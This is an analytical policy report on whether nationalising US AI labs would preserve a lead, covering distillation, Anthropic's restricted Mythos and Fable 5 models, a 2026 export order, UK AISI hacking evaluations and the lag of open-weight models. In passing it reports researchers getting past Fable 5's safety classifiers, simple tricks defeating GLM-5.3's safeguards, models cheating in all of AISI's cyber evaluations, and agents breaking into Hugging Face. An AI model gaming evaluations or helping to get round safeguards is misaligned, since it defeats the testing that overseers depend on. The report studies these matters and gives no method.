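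Neither Lambert nor the Zyphra researcher gives a figure, but both expect the loss to be modest. Kevin Xu, in the newsletter Interconnected, calls it "a temporary setback for some labs". He expects independent companies to suffer most, since large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. If these writers are right, a takeover for this purpose could easily leave the United States with a smaller lead. The case for a takeover is stronger when a sudden advance comes in a field where followers have no data, because a few good examples help most there.

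A closed project also could not affect copies that already exist. Other developers can train on the outputs of any open-weight model they have downloaded, including one that was trained on Claude's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. Abilities that leaked before a takeover would therefore keep spreading, though training on an old model's outputs would not pass on abilities that only newer models have.

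Distillation is an especially serious problem for preventing misuse. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If so, closing the labs after a model has been distilled would not restore those safeguards.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

The labs have tried to limit distillation. Anthropic says it has built systems that look for suspicious traffic patterns and has tightened identity checks for the account types that distillers abused most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Since a company blocked by one lab can turn to another, Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging such data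 in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

These measures don't require a change of ownership, but they have to work very well. A filter that stopped 95 percent of the reported traffic would still have let through about 830,000 exchanges, and DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples to produce its distilled models. The remaining exchanges would have been divided among three companies and might have been of poorer quality, so the filter would have helped, but not as much as closing the service.

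Even when identity checks establish who opened an account, they don't show how the customer will use the answers. A request for help with data analysis looks the same whether the customer wants the analysis itself or an example to train a model on. Anthropic says that mass repetition of narrow requests reveals distillation. A company that made fewer requests would be harder to detect, but it would also collect less training data.

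The government can help without running a lab. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July and, according to Hamit, raised the possibility of putting offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. Such penalties could deter a company that wants foreign customers or American chips. Washington would need better public evidence than Kratsios offered if it wanted other countries to go along. Officials could also require the same identity checks of every American lab, so that no lab would lose business by being strict.

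A lab can go further with its most dangerous models and sell them only to customers it has chosen, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic gave up most of the potential market for that model but kept selling its others, so it got much of the protection of a closed project at far lower cost.

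## Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and how long one firm's lead lasts

Anthropic's best models were restricted twice in 2026. The company first chose to sell Claude Mythos only to selected customers, and in June the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5, a related model already on public sale. Restrictions like these achieve most while no other firm can offer the same ability, and in this case that period was short.

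### Selected customers only

Anthropic announced an early version, Mythos Preview, on April 7. The company reported that the model had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser (Woodward and Rogoyski). Because attackers could use this skill as well as defenders, Anthropic gave the model only to partners working on defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI puts the programme's size at more than $100 million.

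The head start seems to have been useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other models may have found some of them, and disclosing a flaw does not mean every user has installed the fix. Still, a government trying to prevent misuse would want a short lead to produce something like this, and it happened without a government takeover.

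The Cairo Review points out that Anthropic also weakened its own case for independence. The company accepted the main premise of the argument for state control when it called a general-purpose model too dangerous for general release.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually gain nothing dangerous.

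Amazon researchers then got round the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the export-control order on foreign users that led it to switch both models off for everyone. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

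The Commerce Department has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Woodward and Rogoyski confirm that Anthropic received such a letter. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but a ban covering every foreigner was new. Applying export controls to the use of a running model was also new, because foreign customers' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

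The order, which imposed a licensing requirement on one company, also seemed inconsistent with the government's own policy. Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that, according to the Cairo Review, rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day scheme for official testing before release.

On June 26 the government let approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that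 Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including earlier government access to new models, quick warnings about bypasses and a large allocation of computing power for official tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

Anthropic and the government never agreed on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also says testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders mostly have Anthropic's account. The Cairo Review says intelligence agencies probably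 took part as well. Just Security mentions speculation that officials singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

If Anthropic is right that its competitors offered the same help, the order did not keep the capability from anyone. Officials either did not know this or acted anyway. Either way, the order counts against the idea that governments will leave labs alone once a capability has spread.

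### A simulated break-in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far ahead Anthropic's models were at hacking. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's computer network. The model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do so, it has to map the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs.

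AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and gives the model a standard set of hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. In May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved before.

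OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first Mythos Preview. AISI had published results for GPT-5.5 by early May, about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A government that had seized Anthropic in April to keep this ability to itself would also have needed to seize OpenAI within a month.

### What ten attempts can show

Completing the attack once proves that a model can do it in this setting. Three successes in ten attempts are also very unlikely to be a fluke, because a model that succeeded only 1 percent of the time would succeed three or more times in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten attempts.

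Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely, though. At 95 percent confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and six successes with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37 percent of the time. The May results therefore do not establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, or even that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

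Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest of AISI's shorter exercises, which would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on tokens. Both models also beat the trend AISI had estimated in February, in which the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Two competing labs made a similar jump within weeks of each other, which suggests that the jump did not depend on a secret known only to Anthropic.

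For misuse, going from no successes to three in ten attempts matters more than going from three to six. If failures go unnoticed and each attempt is independent, an attacker with a 30 percent success rate has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five tries. With a 60 percent success rate, the chance is 99 percent.

In a real company, somebody might notice the failures. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences in score. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by that month the strongest closed models were completing the network attack six or seven times in ten.

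### Seven weeks at the top

Hacking is only one ability, and the lead in general capability changes hands quickly too. Epoch AI tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions nearly 40 tests at the start. For each one, a curve relates a model's index value C to the score it should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − d)))

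Here d is the difficulty of the test, meaning the index value at which a model would score 50 percent, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50 percent and a model at 152 about 55 percent. Because the tests overlap, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if the old tests have become too easy. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

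GPT-4 held the lead for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Of the models after GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for a little over three months.

These figures exaggerate the turnover between companies in one respect, because they count models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaced o3 with o3-pro, the record stayed with OpenAI. On the count of Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4. Since early 2024, each lab's lead has lasted an average of two to three months.

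Some changes in which model held the record may not have been real. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points. The uncertainty in a single model's score is often larger than that. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 in March 2025, it scored 144.6, with a 90 percent interval from 142.6 to 147.3. That overlaps with o1's interval of 140.9 to 143.7, so o1 might still have been the better model. This makes little practical difference to a government, which could not have relied on either company to stay ahead.

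Globaia's undated page lists the record as 174. That is several points above what Epoch AI's trend would give for late 2026, so the figure is best treated as provisional. Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice, and the current version costs a fifth less per token than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### The firms a state would have to take

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each held Epoch AI's record at some point since 2024. If a government seized only the current leader, another company would probably take the lead before the legal work was finished. The seized company might regain the lead later, but the government would need all three to hold the frontier continuously. A prudent government would also seize xAI, which the Cairo Review counts among the leading labs.

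None of these companies is entirely outside American jurisdiction. Epoch AI lists DeepMind under the United Kingdom, but the US government could at least give orders to DeepMind's American parent company.

The list grows once the government also wants to stop others from catching up:

| Aim | Firms to control | Outside US jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Hold today's best model | Whichever firm leads | None |
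| Stay in front through the next few changes of lead | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and probably xAI | None entirely, but part of DeepMind is in London |
| Keep everyone else from reaching today's level within a year | The same firms and at least DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | At least three, all Chinese |

The last row assumes that Chinese developers keep following at a distance of months, as they have so far.

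### A few letters

A defender of the takeover forecast can use the same count, because it does not matter which of four American companies is ahead if the government controls all four. Woodward and Rogoyski draw here on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state can coerce others when it sits at the hub of a network they depend on. In AI, the hub is a handful of companies and the cloud services that carry their products. The June order shows how fast a government can cut off access through such a hub. Commerce sent one letter, and by that night customers worldwide had lost the model. Nobody could cut off hundreds of developers in dozens of countries this way.

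This is a good reply about the frontier. Four companies under one legal system are much easier to control than a worldwide field, even if the lead changes hands quickly among them. But that control lasts only until someone outside the four catches up.

The order also achieved its effects without a change of ownership. Anthropic kept its staff, weights and research, and within three weeks it had promised the government much of what a soft nationalization would require. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. If the government can get this much by sending a letter, the small number of firms is a better argument for regulating them than for buying them.

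The government would still have to send the same letter to every firm. The June order left GPT-5.5 on sale, so anyone who wanted help with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report could go to OpenAI. Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, no doubt partly because an order aimed at one of them drives its customers to the others.

### The cloud as a control point

According to Amazon's announcement, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offered Fable 5 to customers. Amazon researchers also wrote the report that led to the order. The Cairo Review, relying on press accounts, says that AWS raised the matter with senior officials. It expects cloud companies to become "quasi-regulators" because labs depend on a few of them for training, sales and security monitoring. Control over a release would then be shared by the lab, the cloud company and the government.

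Cloud companies have an advantage over labs as a point of control because there are few of them and their position is more stable. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Although officials cannot predict which lab will lead in two months, they can make a fair guess about whose data centres it will use. A cloud company can check who its customers are, refuse some of them, and notice when one rents enough chips for a large training run.

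But the cloud companies' control has gaps. A lab with its own data centres, such as xAI, depends less on them. Google has both a cloud business and a frontier lab, so it would be policing its competitors and would profit when one of their models went offline. And an American cloud company cannot control a model that runs on Chinese servers or on a customer's own machines.

### Customers who cannot count on access

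Foreign customers learned in June that Washington could cut them off without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop mid-task and had no claim under their contracts. Allies were not exempt at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The Cairo Review's warning that American controls make Chinese open models more attractive is specifically about official discretion. Foreign users can plan if there is a published rule with clear criteria, but not if the government sends a secret letter to one company. An American government that took over the labs would have even more discretion over foreign access than it had in June.

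Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems, although GPS was free and Europe was an ally. An open-weight model is a far cheaper alternative than a fleet of satellites because another developer has already paid to train it.

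The free models are imperfect insurance. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models too. Buyers would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated. The protection they offer depends on how far the free models trail the ones Washington can switch off.

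## Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. This gave customers who feared another cut-off a much stronger free alternative. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluation company Arena. Until then, American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

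K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any other known open-weight model at the time, and handles text, images and video. It finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Along with the weights, Moonshot published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently (listed in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

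The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute K3. Some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large commercial products must carry its branding. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that neither condition applies to internal use. A ministry could therefore run K3 for its own staff without meeting either condition, and criminals would presumably ignore the licence altogether.

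### Having the file and running the model

The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of this memory, which is enough to run the larger gpt-oss model, but storing K3 would take 20 H100s and leave hardly any memory for computation.

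Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis. This is for serving many people efficiently, and a smaller system can also run the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several such machines under heavy traffic. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe also lists a set-up with two servers of older H200 chips (normally 16 chips in total).

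If a chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 of them cost about $1,500 a day and 64 cost about $6,100 a day, or $2.2 million a year. A criminal gang could afford the smaller system for a few days, and any army could afford the larger one permanently. Serving millions of people takes far more chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it ran out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

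Chip controls therefore still have some effect after a developer publishes a model's weights, because they limit how many copies a rival can run at once. That limit matters for a country that wants AI to do a large share of its office work or research, but much less for a cyberattack, where one copy may be enough. People without chips can rent access from a hosting company, but the host can then monitor what they do and refuse to serve them, much as the developer of a closed model can.

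Smaller open models are easier to run but further behind. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla comparison in which the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

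### When the clock starts

The simplest way to measure lag is to count the days between the first closed model to score at least as high as an open model and the public release of the open model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index designed for comparing models over time. He put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and K3 95 days. K3's weights became public on July 27, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4.

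By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If developers published one every three months, each two months behind at release, the lag would average three and a half months.

Epoch AI's estimates are daily averages of this kind. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) covers January 2023 to October 2025 and reports a lag of around three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points for January 1 to May 28, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Since that interval includes the earlier 7 points, the rise from three months to four is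 weak evidence that closed models' lead is growing.

For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. They counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a generous test. When they required the open model's own estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

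The choice of starting date can matter even more. Suppose a lab releases model A on January 1 and a clearly better model B on April 1, and an open model matches A on May 1. Raschka's method gives a lag of four months, because closed models first reached A's level in January. Epoch AI's rule, read literally, gives one month, because A was still the best closed model on March 31. A government that had seized the lab in January would have had sole access to that level of capability for four months.

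The gap can also be checked in points. The record has recently risen by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate than four of how long a state could keep a new level of general ability to itself, at least on the early 2026 data.

### Five lags for one model

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that call for ten years' experience. It also gave each model ten attempts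 at the 32-step network attack described earlier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared its overall ability to that of a closed model from the previous December. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, and found a much shorter lag:

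| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan, though an attacker would need both the skill and the ability to follow the plan.

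Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, differ even more. DeepSeek considered it roughly equal to GPT-5.4, released the month before. It was five months behind on UK AISI's short tasks, and CAISI put it eight months behind overall. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one. But two months later, CAISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which makes a political agenda seem less likely.

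### K3 and GLM-5.3 as hackers

The British and American institutes tested K3 together before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. However, it never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

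In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The lag in these runs also depends on which closed model K3 is compared with. In UK AISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6, released on February 5, had averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, had averaged 22. K3's 17 steps in July put it between the two. The lag is 100 days counting from Mythos Preview, the first closed model to do at least as well as K3, and 161 days counting from Opus 4.6, which K3 had overtaken.

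On September 17, CAISI named Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model for hacking, a title K3 had held only briefly, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

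Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but Epoch AI's results point the same way. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update, and that code reveals where the flaw is. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

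The average lag between open and closed models is a poor guide to when open models will gain a particular dangerous ability. The best open model in July could not finish an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, but within about three months researchers had used its successor to break into Firefox. K3 and GLM-5.3 were tested differently and on different browsers, so their results are not directly comparable.

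### From months to capability

A lag of four months can be a small difference in ability or a large one, depending on how fast the leaders are moving. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every D months, closed models that are L months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table shows what this means when the best closed model can do tasks that take a person eight hours:

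| Doubling time | Factor for a 4-month lag | Open model's task length | Factor for a 7-month lag | Open model's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.0 hours | 3.4 | 2.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 | 3.3 hours |
| 207 days | 1.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.0 | 3.9 hours |

These figures illustrate the conversion and are not measurements of K3. The middle row uses Mozilla's estimate for closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla fitted a curve to task lengths measured by the research nonprofit METR and found open models 4.4 months behind. By the same calculation, the task length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection extends a fitted curve a long way, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it shows that the lag in months need not stay constant.

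For hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, lags closed models by 5.7 months. The length of tasks that models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months, so closed models could handle tasks twice as long. Such factors should be treated with care because they depend on how many tokens a model can use. The same summary reports that when researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use up to 10 million tokens on tasks it had failed, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at that doubling time. The leading models also gain from longer runs, but a determined attacker with a slightly older model may use more tokens on each target than a test does.

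Whether a factor of two in task length matters in practice also depends on the job. If a dangerous job takes a skilled person three hours, a model with a four-hour limit can do it more than half the time, and one with an eight-hour limit is only somewhat more reliable. If the job takes seven hours, the four-hour model will usually fail.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Some of the likely errors make open models look better than they are. Edwards and Emberson say open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. The private test is harder and calls for longer work, so tuning may explain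 only part of why the gap is wider there. *How far behind are open models* compares separate public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Weaker models struggle with longer work because small errors add up. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 98 percent of the time and another 93 percent, a gap of just five points on a test made of short questions. If the job has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model finishes in 52 percent of attempts and the second in only 10 percent.

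Closed labs also hold some models back. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results, and Raschka counts only those on public sale, so neither includes a lab's unreleased models. A government that seized a lab would get those models too. If the lab usually keeps a model to itself for two months before selling it, the government's head start would be two months longer than the published lag.

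Other errors make open models look worse than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out their full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their test questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

Most importantly, an open model can improve after its release. Anybody can add better tools, train the model further for one kind of work, or remove its refusals. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. A lag measured on release day doesn't include these later changes. Open models can also be cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full run at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.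 The extra attempts are a great advantage, but only if the cheaper model occasionally succeeds.

Because of these errors, the published lags are probably too short for a state that wants to stay ahead on the hardest and longest tasks, but they may be too long for ordinary programming and office work, where a company can adapt a model and check its output.

### What a takeover could still gain

A takeover can prevent misuse only until the first open model reaches the dangerous level. For the ability to build exploits, that took about five months, by Anthropic's account. Fasano and colleagues say that the partners with access to Mythos Preview used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A government that had seized Anthropic and OpenAI in April could have ordered the same work, but Z.ai would still have been free to publish GLM-5.3. The seizure would have given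 defenders extra months only if Z.ai had depended on American models for its progress.

Publishing model weights also helps some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both can be true, because a technology company has staff who can deploy a new model overnight and a hospital usually doesn't.

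A short military lead is more useful. In July the best closed models could take full control of the target for about half the flaws in ExploitBench, while K3 could not do so for any. This was an advantage for an army planning a cyber operation that summer, even if it lasted only until autumn. A lead that short would be much less useful for weapons that take years to build. A lead of four to seven months would also leave little room for the six-month safety pause in the earlier example.

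The lead over a rival state may also be shorter than the lag of open models. China's army can download anything Moonshot publishes, so it never has to be further behind than the best open model its chips can run. It could be closer if Chinese companies gave it better models than they release. Moonshot was selling access to K3 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, and must have had the model internally before that.

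Open models weaken the case for a takeover most when the government's aim is secure access. A government can afford 64 accelerators, and a model three to six months old is good enough for most office work. But the best open model in December 2026 was Chinese. Raschka put the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. An American agency that wants to avoid both a vendor's veto and Chinese models has to accept that extra lag.

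## The American debate over restricting Chinese open-weight models

Although the U.S. government cannot seize Moonshot or Z.ai, it can try to stop Americans from using their open-weight models. On July 20, 2026, four days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to do this. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes the Axios report, describes regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, but not a ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List.

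### The industry letter and what followed

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, responded on July 24 with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and some of the US military's systems. They also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Some signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models and Microsoft hosts such models for its customers.

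Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the signatories and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed the next day, and the list later grew to more than 200 names, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic did not sign and published its own statement.

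In early August most American officials agreed that Chinese open models were a threat but disagreed about what to do (Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). By October 15 the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November the Commerce Department turned to chips instead, with a new rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule of 2025 (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

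The same month, a report from two House committees recommended that the United States build up its own open-weight models. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) thought this was the report's best idea. At the start of December, American companies were still using Chinese models freely.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot see how people use it, add a safeguard or switch it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly with Z.ai, call publication one-directional because the developer of a closed model can release its weights later but cannot take them back. A company that runs a model as a service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas each user of an open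 model has to install the fixed version, and some never will.

Users also make new versions of the models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A website could recognize exact copies of a banned file by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Chinese models, already checks these fingerprints to detect tampering. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a filter would miss the altered copy. A government therefore has to aim its restrictions at people and companies.

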